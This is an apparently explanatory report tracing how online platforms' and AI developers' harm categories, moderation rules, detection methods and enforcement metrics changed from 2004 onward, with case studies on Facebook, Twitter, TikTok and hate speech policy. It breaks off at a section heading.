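# How the harm categories of online platforms and AI developers have changed since 2004

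## What is a harm taxonomy, and how can its changes be traced?

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm that a company, regulator or researcher recognises, with a definition of each. Each entry, such as harassment or self-harm, is a harm category. Online platforms like Facebook and YouTube use these lists to decide which posts to remove. AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic use them to decide which requests their chatbots should refuse and which users to ban. The work of writing and enforcing the lists and the company teams that do it are both called trust and safety.

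The lists change often. Facebook, founded in 2004, started with a few broad phrases, while TikTok had 30 separate policy areas by 2024, according to *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers* (Inserra, 2024). David Inserra helped write the rules at Meta, Facebook's parent company, before he joined the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He notes that the published rules often rest on more detailed, confidential ones. Anyone tracing when and why a category changed therefore has to ask whether the change was in the published rules or the confidential ones.

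### One post through a platform

Someone in the United States shared a picture of Abdullah Öcalan on Instagram on January 25, 2021, and called for discussion of his solitary confinement in a Turkish prison. Öcalan co-founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the US and the EU designate as terrorist. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Facebook's and Instagram's moderation decisions, describes what happened to the post in its ruling *Öcalan's isolation*.

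In its public rule, the top layer, Facebook told users that it removed praise of or support for people and groups on its list of dangerous individuals and organisations. Both Öcalan and the PKK were on that list. Facebook did not publicly define "support" until June 2021.

Facebook also gave moderators internal guidance, in which it defined a "call to action in support" as a call to do something that furthers a listed organisation or its cause. In 2017, partly because of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, it wrote further internal guidance that allowed users to discuss the conditions in which a listed person is held.

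Facebook's software then flagged the post, and a moderator labelled it as support for Öcalan and the PKK. According to Meta (2022), one model usually predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Meta orders the reviewers' queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

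Facebook removed the post on February 12. When the user appealed, Facebook told the user that it had no capacity to review the decision because of COVID-19, although a second moderator did review it and agreed with the first. Facebook discovered only after the Board took up the case that it had never carried its 2017 guidance over to the review system it adopted in 2018. It restored the post on April 23.

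The last layer is a row of figures. For each policy area, such as hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the prevalence of violations, how much content the company acted on, the share it found before users reported it, how much users appealed, and how much the company restored. In these figures, the Öcalan post would have counted as one removal, probably one that the company found itself, and later as one restoration, but nothing would have shown that moderators were missing an exception. The post may never have counted as an appeal, because Meta's appeals figures from early 2020 to early 2022 left out users who could register disagreement but had no opportunity for review, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*.

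### One prompt through an AI developer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for fifty insulting messages to send to a classmate, each in the voice of a different invented person. The public layer here is the developer's usage policy, the binding rules on what people may do with its products. The policy will normally forbid harassment, but a written rule does not stop a model from answering. The developer therefore trains the model until it tends to decline such requests, either by giving it examples of good and bad replies or by rewarding the replies that human raters or another model prefer. Many developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the prompt, the reply or both, and blocks the exchange if the score for a category passes a set level. The developer can also warn the user, or suspend or ban the account.

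These layers can use different lists of categories. A guard model, for example, may have a handful while the usage policy has dozens. Rewriting the usage policy also doesn't change the model's behaviour until the developer retrains the model or changes the instructions it runs under.

Another difference from social media is that the statistics platforms built on views and user reports work poorly for private conversations. A public post has viewers, and some of them report it. The person who wants the fifty messages will not report the chat, and the classmate never sees it.

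### Six kinds of change

A company can alter its list in six ways.

- *Add.* It writes a rule for something it had not named. Inserra gives the example of the Tide Pod Challenge, in which people dared one another to eat laundry detergent capsules; platforms had to adjust or add rules on dangerous viral challenges.
- *Split.* It divides one entry into finer ones. Facebook (2019), in slides on its policy process, described more granular definitions for the attacks in one tier of its hate speech rules, in the hope that its software could then detect more of them.
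- *Merge.* It moves one entry under another. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company announced that enforcement against "violence inducing conspiracy networks" would move under its policy on violence and incitement.
- *Rename.* It changes the title. On January 7, 2025 Meta's section on "hate speech" became "hateful conduct", as Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, recorded.
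- *Narrow.* It keeps the entry but covers less with it. In the same edit Meta began to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.
- *Drop.* It deletes an entry. Meta also removed the line that had banned claims that certain people were responsible for spreading COVID-19.

Whether an edit counts as dropping or narrowing depends on the level at which one counts. When Meta dropped a line about COVID-19, it narrowed the category of hateful conduct. Two researchers could correctly report different numbers of dropped rules for the same edit if one counts lines and the other counts headings.

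### How companies find violations, and how they count them

The simplest way to find banned material is hash matching. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule, a program computes a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and stores the hash in a bank. The program then computes a hash for each new upload and compares it with those in the bank. A bank may belong to one company or be shared by many. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) notes that Meta takes part in a shared database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism and probably keeps another in-house.

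Hash matching finds only copies of material that someone has already judged, and it has trouble with near-copies. Meta gives the example of three pictures: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a version in which two changed words make the headline true. Matching that is loose enough to catch the screenshot also removes the accurate version.

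Wrongly adding an image to the bank also causes copies of it to be wrongly removed. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerned a drawing of police violence that Meta had mistakenly put in a bank, which led to its removal across the platform. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 98% of the appeals, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

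A classifier can assess material that nobody has seen before. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* describes classifiers as models that sort data such as posts into categories based on their features. A company usually trains one on past human decisions, and Meta says that a new type of detection may start with low confidence and become accurate after thousands of human decisions. A classifier depends closely on the taxonomy because somebody has to define a category and label examples before the software can learn it. If the labels are wrong, the software learns the errors, so in the Öcalan case the Board told Facebook to remove the mistaken decisions from its training data where necessary.

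Platforms publish two main statistics about all this. The first is the proactive rate, which Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines as follows:

proactive rate = content the company found and acted on before any user reported it ÷ all content it acted on

If users post 1,000 violating items in a quarter and the company acts on 100 of them, 95 of which it found before anyone complained, its proactive rate is 95%, even though 900 items remain online. Meta acknowledges this gap, and adds that the rate doesn't measure how long detection took or how many people saw the content first. The rate can also change without any change in detection. If spammers post the same malicious link ten million times and the company catches it before users report it, the rate rises during the attack.

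The other statistic is prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of violating content. If everything on the imaginary platform drew 10 million views, and the 1,000 bad items drew 5,000 of them, prevalence would be 0.05%. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples views, so a post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its number of views, and reviewers label the sampled content. The estimate includes posts that the company removed too late or reviewed wrongly, and posts that nobody reported. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric for that reason.

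Prevalence is the better measure of what users see, but it gives every view equal weight, however severe the content, and an average over billions of views can hide a small group of people who see a great deal of violating content. It also depends on the people who label the content. Between two reporting periods in 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed workflows. Language models are now taking over some of this labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that draws a daily sample weighted towards risky and widely seen content, has a language model label it, and corrects the estimate for the weighting. Meta has announced that it will use AI tools to measure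 prevalence in its next reports, so a jump in those figures could come from the new method.

Content is "violating" if it breaks the rules in force at the time. When a company narrows a category, the prevalence of violating content can fall without any change in what people post or see.

Neither statistic counts wrongful removals. Meta tracks those with a third, precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content the company acted on that truly broke a rule. A 2025 dispute shows why the three have to be read together. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved enforcement mistakes in the US since January, while prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, replied that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations.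 SMEX has a point, since a company that removes less will remove less by mistake. Steady prevalence partly answers this criticism, but only weakly for hateful conduct, because Meta had narrowed that rule in January.

### The same harm under different headings

Comparing companies is also difficult because they sort the same material, such as misinformation, differently. Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024), in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, gathered the published lists and found misinformation among "ideological harms" in one academic taxonomy and "sociotechnical harms" in another. YouTube gives misinformation its own heading, while Meta and TikTok place it under "integrity and authenticity". Jo and colleagues then built their own taxonomy, which puts false news and conspiracy theories under "information harms" but get-rich-quick schemes under "clickbait", because those videos attract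 viewers in the same way as other clickbait.

They also noticed that many lists sort harms by more than one principle. An insult is visible in the content, a scam depends on the poster's intent, and emotional harm depends on the effect on the viewer. Domínguez Hernández, Ramokapane and colleagues (2023), in *Co-creating a Transdisciplinary Map of Technology-mediated Harms, Risks and Vulnerabilities*, attribute such differences to the purpose of the taxonomy. Computer scientists tend to build taxonomies to detect and mitigate harmful content, and social scientists to define harms and collect evidence about them.

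A single post can fall under several categories even on one company's list. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* concerned a fake video in which the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to endorse an online game. The Board found that the post broke Meta's rules on fraud, spam and advertising, and that under the misinformation policy it should have carried a label while it was up. A researcher who looked only at misinformation removals would have missed it.

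### Where the record of changes comes from

The main collection of old platform rules is the Platform Governance Archive, which the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society created in 2021 and the University of Bremen now hosts. *Platform Governance Archive (PGA) v1* (Katzenbach, Kopps and colleagues, 2023), the original dataset, covers Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube from 2005 to 2021. The team reduced 15,039 snapshots from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, to 1,071 distinct versions of policies. A later release expanded the archive to 79 policies from 18 platforms, monitored daily, according to the institute. The archive now also follows generative AI services. The documents it tracks include terms of service, community standards, privacy policies and rules for advertisers and developers.

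Katzenbach and colleagues warn that each date in the older dataset is the day their system registered the document, which can be some days after the company published it. They also collected at most one new version a week. The dates are therefore precise enough to place a rule in a given month, but not to show whether it came the day before or the day after a scandal.

The systematic record is much shorter for AI developers. Open Terms Archive, a project that saves successive versions of online terms, hosted a volunteer collection on 48 generative AI services from September 2023 to December 2025. A newer collection in the project, on servers in Bremen, has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since November 11, 2025. There are also commercial trackers, such as ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, which lists a restructured Anthropic usage policy that took effect on November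 12, 2026. For anything before September 2023, researchers depend mostly on general web archives and on what the developers kept online.

Some companies publish their own change logs. Meta's shows added and struck-out text side by side, and reporters used it in January 2025 to list what Meta had removed, as in Futurism's *Regressive Tendencies* (2025). Such a log is quick to use and exact, but the company controls it, so an independent copy is a useful check. Announcements are a poorer source than either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, admitted that it was a mistake to respond to Meta's video about the coming changes before any of them appeared in the written rules.

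All these sources are seriously limited because they record public text, and enforcement can change independently of it. Facebook's public standards grew to 27 pages in April 2018, but Bickert (2018) explained in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that the company was releasing guidelines its moderators already used. Lev-Ram (2018) also reported in *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines* that the code was not new. Anyone measuring only the length of the standards would mistake this release for a burst of rule-making.

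Differences in enforcement that don't appear in the public rules are harder to detect. The exception that covered the Öcalan post was missing from moderators' working guidance for three years. Facebook had never published the exception, so no archive of public rules could have shown that it was gone. The fake Ronaldo video broke a published rule that Meta let only specialised teams enforce. The post drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 user reports, and stayed up until the Board selected the case.

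## How did the first platform rules grow into long lists?

Facebook had confidential rules before it had public ones. According to The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself*, the company opened in 2004 with few written rules. Charlotte Willner joined three years later as one of its first moderators and worked from about a page of guidance, which people in the office shortened to "If something makes you feel bad in your gut, take it down." For *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) interviewed Willner and her husband Dave, who later ran Facebook's content policy. He remembered a list of "things like Hitler and naked people", with no framework to explain why they were on it. Stylianou, Zingales and Di Stefano (2022) note in *Is Facebook Keeping Up with International Standards on Freedom of Expression?* that Facebook introduced its public Community Standards only in 2010.

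YouTube, which opened in 2005, also started with one page of rules. In mid-2006 it had sixty people to review all the videos that users flagged. Ten of them handled breaches of the terms of service, using a page of bullet points on topics such as animal abuse, blood, visible nudity and pornography. By that autumn the page had become a six-page booklet.

Twitter and Reddit intervened less. Klonick describes Twitter as the least policed of the big platforms. According to Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Twitter's founders formed their approach to moderation at Blogger, a blogging service they had created earlier. For years Twitter's rule on abusive behaviour covered only "direct, specific threats of violence against others". Reddit handed much of its moderation to volunteers, who write rules for their own communities, subject to a sitewide set. Reddit told users to "use your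 best judgment" when tagging posts as unsuitable for the workplace.

Many sites still used general words in their rules well into the 2010s. Gillespie collected rules against violence that was "gratuitous", "unnecessary", "gruesome" or "extreme", and wondered whether this meant ordinary violence was acceptable. Other rules, taken literally, would have let a moderator delete almost anything. Foursquare, a location-sharing app, banned "negativity directed at another person", and Skype at one time forbade users to embarrass one another.

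### From general words to definitions

A rule based on moderators' gut reactions gives consistent results only while the moderators react alike. Facebook's first moderators were mostly recent graduates in California, and its users were mostly American college students. Both groups soon changed. Facebook opened an office in Dublin in January 2009, began to outsource moderation, and added a centre in Hyderabad in 2010. At YouTube, uploads rose from 20 hours of video a minute in May 2009 to 48 hours in May 2011.

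Klonick uses a distinction from legal theory to explain why YouTube and Facebook moved from standards to rules as volume grew and moderators became more numerous and varied. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard. It states its purpose directly and fits unusual cases, but two police officers may apply it differently. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. It is easy to enforce and leaves officers little discretion, but it catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones.

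Dave Willner wrote most of Facebook's first rulebook in 2009, at roughly 15,000 words. (Klonick's article gives both late 2008 and November 2009 for the start of his team; The New Yorker's chronology fits the earlier date.) His early drafts told moderators to remove things that were "mean, or racist, or bullying". He dropped these instructions because forty moderators would not agree on what was racist. He compared the new method to technical writing, explaining that moderators can reliably delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes. By 2018 the internal document was more than eighty pages long.

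Jud Hoffman, who joined Facebook as global policy manager, applied the same method to threats. His team defined a credible threat by four elements, which were time, place, method and target, and Facebook removed any post that specified at least three. A post saying that its writer would shoot a named person on Friday was removed because it gave a method, a target and a time, while a post wishing that person dead fell short because it gave only a target. This definition is much longer than "no threats" and leaves more posts online.

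Bullying was harder to break down, because its usual definition depends on a history between two people that a moderator can't see. Facebook instead decided to remove a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that some people exploited this rule, and he told Klonick he didn't know whether the decision had been right.

Mistakes also lengthened the lists. In 2007 YouTube took down a video of Egyptian police beating a protester. The video had no title, and the reviewers had no way of knowing what it was. YouTube restored it after recognizing its value as human rights evidence and, in the words of its lawyer Nicole Wong, "had to create another exception to the no-violence rule". YouTube kept annotating and reissuing its moderators' booklet, and wrote many of the new entries as exceptions to older ones.

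A policy employee at LiveJournal, a blogging site, told Gillespie, using an old saying, that every traffic light is a tombstone. In the same way, each published rule probably marks a controversy that the previous rules did not cover. Reddit offers a rough check on this because its thousands of communities have their own rules. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that communities with fewer than ten posts and comments a day had 4.32 rules on average, and the largest had 9.26. This is consistent with more traffic bringing more incidents and so more rules, but the study compares communities of different sizes and does not follow the same ones as they grow.

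### Twitter's rules, 2006 to 2022

Twitter launched in 2006 and published its first page of rules in 2009. The main pressure to extend them came in 2014 with GamerGate, a campaign of harassment against women in the video game industry that included rape and death threats. In 2015 the company banned sharing intimate images without consent. It also banned promoting violence against people on grounds such as race, religion or gender identity, the first in a series of hate speech rules.

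On December 30, 2015, Twitter issued a new set of Twitter Rules. Klonick found that the apparent expansion came mostly from gathering separate pages and policies into one place. The wording on threats did change around then, and by early 2016 it covered threatening or promoting violence in general, including terrorism, and no longer required a threat to be direct and specific. In December 2017, Twitter added a ban on accounts affiliated with groups that use or promote violence against civilians.

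In June 2019 Twitter cut its main rules page from about 2,500 words to fewer than 600 and left the detail to linked pages. From 2020 much of what the company added was a different kind of response, the warning label. It labeled misleading posts about the US election and COVID-19 and, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, links to Russian and Belarusian state-affiliated media. Elon Musk bought the company that October.

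The length of Twitter's public rules page does not reliably show how many rules the company had. The same was true of Facebook's public page when it released its internal guidelines in 2018.

### TikTok's guidelines, word by word

Chan, Su and Shore (2023) made the most detailed measurement of one platform's text in *Shifting platform values in community guidelines*. They collected 25,641 Wayback Machine snapshots of TikTok's US community guidelines from December 10, 2018 to March 7, 2022, removed the duplicates, and split the text into 1,429 sentences. Two coders marked each sentence for eight values, such as safety, privacy and authenticity. The coders agreed closely in a trial on a tenth of the sample, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement).

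The biggest jump in TikTok's guidelines came on January 8, 2020, when they grew from 618 words to 2,001. The number of sentences rose by only a third, to 99, so the average sentence grew from about eight words to about twenty. TikTok had mostly replaced short prohibitions with longer explanations. A second expansion, on December 15, 2020, brought the total to 136 sentences.

Chan and colleagues also counted how often two values appeared in the same sentence. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight values, 14 occurred at least once in December 2018, and 24 did by March 2022. TikTok was increasingly justifying a rule with several values at once, such as safety and accountability.

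Their close reading is more useful than the counts for tracing categories. The January 2020 version had a new section called "Integrity and authenticity", which grouped together spam, fake engagement and misleading content, all of which TikTok had already discouraged in 2018. By March 2022 the list had also grown to include a section on videos that TikTok would leave online but not recommend in its main feed, such as very short clips, static images and "low-quality" content.

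A platform's written rules could also lag behind its practice. Leaked documents showed in September 2019 that TikTok was making some videos visible only to the people who had posted them. TikTok's guidelines did not mention limits on what users could discover until December 2020.

### Which categories do platforms share?

Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, compared the guidelines of fourteen platforms as they stood between June and August 2021. Nine were mainstream, such as Facebook, TikTok and Twitch, and five were platforms the researchers call fringe (Parler, Gab, MeWe, Rumble and 4chan). One researcher read all the guidelines and created categories until no new ones emerged, which produced fifteen main categories and twenty-five subcategories. When platforms categorized something differently, the researchers followed the majority. They put doxxing, the malicious publication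 of private information, under fraud because twelve platforms did.

The table counts the platforms in Singhal and colleagues' comparison for twelve of the fifteen categories.

| Category | Ban | Ban in part | Allow | No stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud, impersonation, doxxing and spam | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intellectual property violations | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
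| Human trafficking and illegal activities | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Harassment and bullying | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Promotion of self-harm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Violence, incitement and gore | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation and election integrity | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fake engagement | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Adult nudity and sexual content | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

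The coders recorded partial bans on child sexual exploitation at three platforms, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. This probably reflects how they treated exceptions, since US law requires every platform to prohibit such images.

Most of the disagreement is between mainstream and fringe platforms. All nine mainstream platforms ban hate speech, harassment, misinformation and the promotion of self-harm. All five fringe platforms allow misinformation, although Rumble does so with qualifications. Gillespie's earlier claim that every social media platform prohibits hate speech was true of the prominent sites he studied but not of Gab or 4chan. Mainstream standards by then covered subjects well beyond the early lists, including influence operations, as the Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) noted.

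Mainstream platforms also differ on nudity. Gillespie found that some sites banned anything sexually suggestive, some banned nudity, and some banned only explicit or pornographic material. Blogger, Tumblr and Flickr allowed even pornography when he wrote. Facebook and LinkedIn required real names, while Twitter and YouTube asked only that users not impersonate others.

Platforms' rules are similar partly because of copying. Instagram took its first guidelines from Flickr, and Gillespie found dozens of smaller sites that had copied a big platform's whole document and changed the name. Apps also have to meet Apple's rules to appear in its store, and the large platforms all have to satisfy users, advertisers and lawmakers.

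Platforms can still use the same heading for different rules. Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet*, studied 43 of the most visited websites that host users' content. Of the 8,514 pages they gathered, 1,302 contained policy on copyright, harmful speech or misleading content. One coder labelled each platform's text and a second checked it, producing 11,361 labelled passages. Only 21 of the 43 platforms defined anything they moderated. Definitions made up 6.6% of the passages that described forbidden harmful speech and 2.3% of those on misleading content; the rest were examples. These shares are probably somewhat too low, because the coders counted a passage as an example unless it contained a phrase such as "we define".

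Law seems to matter here. Of the passages that cited a legal requirement as the reason for moderating, 73.5% concerned copyright, where the United States has a detailed statute. For harmful speech, the platforms mostly cited community, trust and safety, and each was free to decide what those meant in practice.

### How terrorism became a category of its own

The rules YouTube's reviewers used in 2006 mentioned blood but not terrorism. When Islamic State (ISIS) began circulating videos of beheadings, platforms could remove them as graphic violence, and Gillespie discusses them under that heading. The category fit poorly because its rules existed mainly to protect viewers from shock, while the new worry was that an armed group was using the platforms to recruit and to frighten people. ISIS also published glossy recruitment magazines, which need not show any blood, while news footage of a bombing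 may show a great deal.

Platforms therefore began to name terrorism separately, as Twitter did in its rule on threats by early 2016. By February 2016, Facebook also had dedicated teams that looked for and removed posts and profiles linked to terrorist activity. It reviewed almost everything else only after a user had flagged it.

Platforms also separated rules about speakers from rules about content. A rule on dangerous organisations, like the one in the Öcalan case, covers support for listed names whatever a particular post looks like. Facebook had its list by 2017, when it wrote the internal exception that later went missing. That exception shows the drawback of the approach, because once a name is on the list, the company has to spell out which mentions of it are harmless. Companies also choose the names differently. Parler counted only groups that the US government officially recognises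 as terrorist, while Twitter wrote its own criteria. Stylianou and colleagues call terrorism a blind spot for Facebook and for the international bodies that might have guided it.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft also pooled some of their detection and created the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which maintains the shared database of hashes. A similar method was already used to find child abuse images. Microsoft's tool for this, PhotoDNA, turns a picture grey, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number, so that the resulting fingerprint survives small alterations. For child abuse images, the companies could start from a known collection of about 720,000 illegal pictures. The boundary of terrorist material is less settled. A match means that another member judged the item to be terrorist content, which is weaker evidence when members define terrorism differently.

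A hash database cannot identify a live broadcast, because there is no earlier copy to match. Gillespie had already described criminals streaming their violence on Facebook Live and similar services before March 15, 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. Hashes became useful only afterwards, against re-uploads, and Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. Two months later, it announced that anyone who broke its most serious rules, including the one on dangerous organisations, would lose access to live video for a set period after a first offence. This restricted who could use the feature without banning any new kind of content, since Facebook could not judge a broadcast before it began.

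### Do longer lists mean stricter rules?

New categories sometimes widened what the rules covered. Twitter's additions of 2015 to 2017 covered conduct it had previously tolerated, and platforms that named terrorism in their rules could remove recruitment material that a rule about gore would not cover.

Yet much of the added text sets out what is allowed. Pinterest at first banned all sexually explicit or pornographic images in one line. In 2014 it replaced this with a much longer rule that allowed artistic, scientific and educational nudes, and it later added example pictures to clarify the exceptions. Similarly, in Singhal and colleagues' table, Gab and 4chan ban violent and gory content outright, while Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter, with far more elaborate policies, ban it only in part. This is weak evidence that 4chan is stricter, because the big platforms put more exceptions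 in writing, for documentary footage for example, and 4chan's flat ban is little guide to what its volunteers actually delete.

Detailed written rules can also lead a platform to repeat a bad decision. In September 2016 Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, first from a Norwegian journalist's post and then from the page of the Norwegian daily *Aftenposten*.

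Facebook's trainers had used that picture to teach moderators what to delete, on the grounds that it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented. Many press reports nevertheless treated the removals as thoughtless. Facebook restored the picture after more than a week of international criticism.

A platform can tighten its policy without adding to its published rules. In December 2016 Facebook began working with fact-checkers to mark false news stories as "disputed", but by October 2017 it had still added no wording to its Community Standards that could refer to the change. Gillespie suggests that Facebook may have seen no need for a rule because it was labelling the stories, not prohibiting them, or that the published guidelines may have lagged behind the policy.

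## Why did hate speech rules widen and then narrow?

A company can widen a hate speech rule by adding protected characteristics, such as race or religion, or by banning more kinds of statements about people who have them. *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) traced both kinds of change on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube, from each platform's founding to April 2023. The paper came from a free speech project led by Justitia, a Danish think tank, and argues for narrower rules, but its counts come from archived policies that anyone can check.

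The average hate speech policy listed fewer than five protected characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. YouTube's list grew from two characteristics in 2005, race and ethnicity, to fourteen by the end of 2019, including caste, immigration status and being a victim of a major event.

The list of forbidden statements grew too. Mchangama and colleagues give percentages of the eight platforms, which the table converts into numbers of platforms.

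| Speech that the hate speech policy explicitly bans | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats or incitement to violence | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Support for organised hate groups | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Statements of inferiority | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Dehumanising speech | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Calls for exclusion or segregation | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Denying or mocking historical atrocities | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
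| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Expressions of contempt or disgust | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursing at a protected group | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most platforms had a rule on threats by 2018 and added rules on milder or less direct speech later, if at all. A platform with a zero may still have banned the speech under another policy. Twitter had no hate speech policy in 2014, but it banned direct, specific threats against anyone.

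Facebook's first terms of use, from 2004, had no hate speech clause. A year later it banned content that was "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable". The earliest Community Standards that Mchangama and colleagues could trace, from 2011, forbade "singling out" people on nine grounds. In 2012 Facebook replaced "singling out" with the somewhat narrower word "attacks". It did not publicly define an attack until 2018, when it set out three tiers. The first covered violent and dehumanising speech, the second statements of inferiority, contempt or disgust, and the third slurs and calls for exclusion. In August 2020 Facebook added harmful stereotypes to the rule, and in October it banned Holocaust denial. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had opposed that ban but said that data on rising antisemitic violence had changed his mind.

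Some additions filled gaps in the list of protected characteristics. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook trained moderators to protect white men but not Black children. Race was on the list but age was not, and moderators did not protect groups defined by both. From March 2020 Facebook protected age when a post paired it with a protected characteristic.

Companies also narrowed their rules during these years. YouTube banned slurs and malicious stereotypes in 2006, dropped both terms in 2008 and brought them back in 2019. In June 2021 Facebook specified that its rule protected people, not concepts or institutions, so users could attack a religion more freely than they could attack its believers. It added an exception for satire that November, after the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a meme about the Armenian genocide.

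### What pushed the rules outwards?

Mchangama and colleagues describe the changes without testing their causes, but they mention several pressures, including Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which threatened platforms with large fines for leaving illegal content online, and the advertising boycott of July 2020, joined by more than 1,200 businesses and civil society groups. Facebook added its rules on stereotypes and Holocaust denial within three months of the boycott, which suggests the boycott may have contributed. The German law explains less, because platforms widened their rules at different times, some before it and some after.

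They also mention "censorship envy", a term from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. Once a platform protects one group, it has trouble explaining to other groups why they should not have the same protection. This would help explain why the lists of protected characteristics kept growing, although they have no direct evidence that groups lobbied to be added.

The evidence that platforms copied each other is stronger. Twitter and Reddit adopted hate speech policies later than the others, and both began with much longer lists of protected characteristics than the early platforms had. Twitter started with ten in 2017 and added only caste afterwards. Both companies had publicly defended permissive speech rules for more than a decade, so they probably borrowed the lists from other platforms.

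*How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time* (Dubois and Reepschlager, 2024) compares policies and company blog posts from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit between 2005 and 2020. It finds that the definitions became more complex in phases. It also finds that the companies at first expected users to deal with abuse, and over time also assigned the task to themselves, their software and outside bodies such as civil society groups.

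Reddit's history fits this account. The company long tolerated communities devoted to racist material, then introduced quarantine, which kept an offensive community online but removed it from general listings and put it behind a warning page. Users could still choose to click through the warning. Reddit did not adopt a sitewide rule against hate until 2020. Of the eight platforms in *Scope Creep*, only Reddit had not widened its rule since first writing one.

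### The case against wide rules

Mchangama and colleagues judge the rules by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. The treaty binds states, but six of the eight platforms have said they will respect international human rights standards. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Under Article 19(3), any further limit on speech must be clearly written, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary for that aim. Mchangama and colleagues think a ban on inciting violence meets this standard, but bans on stereotypes, conspiracy theories or the denial of atrocities generally do not. They acknowledge that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted wider limits, closer to what the platforms now ban.

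Their second argument is that wide rules, enforced by software on billions of posts, silence some of the people they are meant to protect. Facebook suspended the writer Ijeoma Oluo after she posted screenshots of racist messages and death threats she had received. In June 2019 YouTube widened its policy and promptly removed the channels of Scott Allsop, a history teacher who had uploaded archive footage about Nazi propaganda. It restored them after press coverage. According to a review by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user in May 2021, possibly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

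These cases are stronger evidence of careless enforcement than of rules that were too broad. Facebook's rule already allowed people to share someone else's hate speech to raise awareness, and YouTube's had an exception for educational videos. A company could respond by narrowing the rule, but it could also improve its software or send more cases to human reviewers. Meta reduced the amount of hate speech it acted on without narrowing its rule. In late 2022 it reported acting on 10.6 million pieces on Facebook in a quarter, down from 13.5 million in the previous one, and credited software that had become better at recognising banter between friends.

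Wrongful removals are hard to avoid because hateful posts are rare. In *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* (Christopher, 2026), Olivier Boutin, a Berkeley doctoral student who studies political misinformation, described a choice between catching 95% of hateful speech while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else, and catching 99% while wrongly flagging 5%. If 1,000 of a million posts are hateful, the stricter setting catches 40 more of them but wrongly flags about 40,000 more harmless posts. Few people would accept that many wrongful flags to remove 40 crude jokes, but some would to remove 40 credible threats.

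### How Twitter and YouTube loosened theirs

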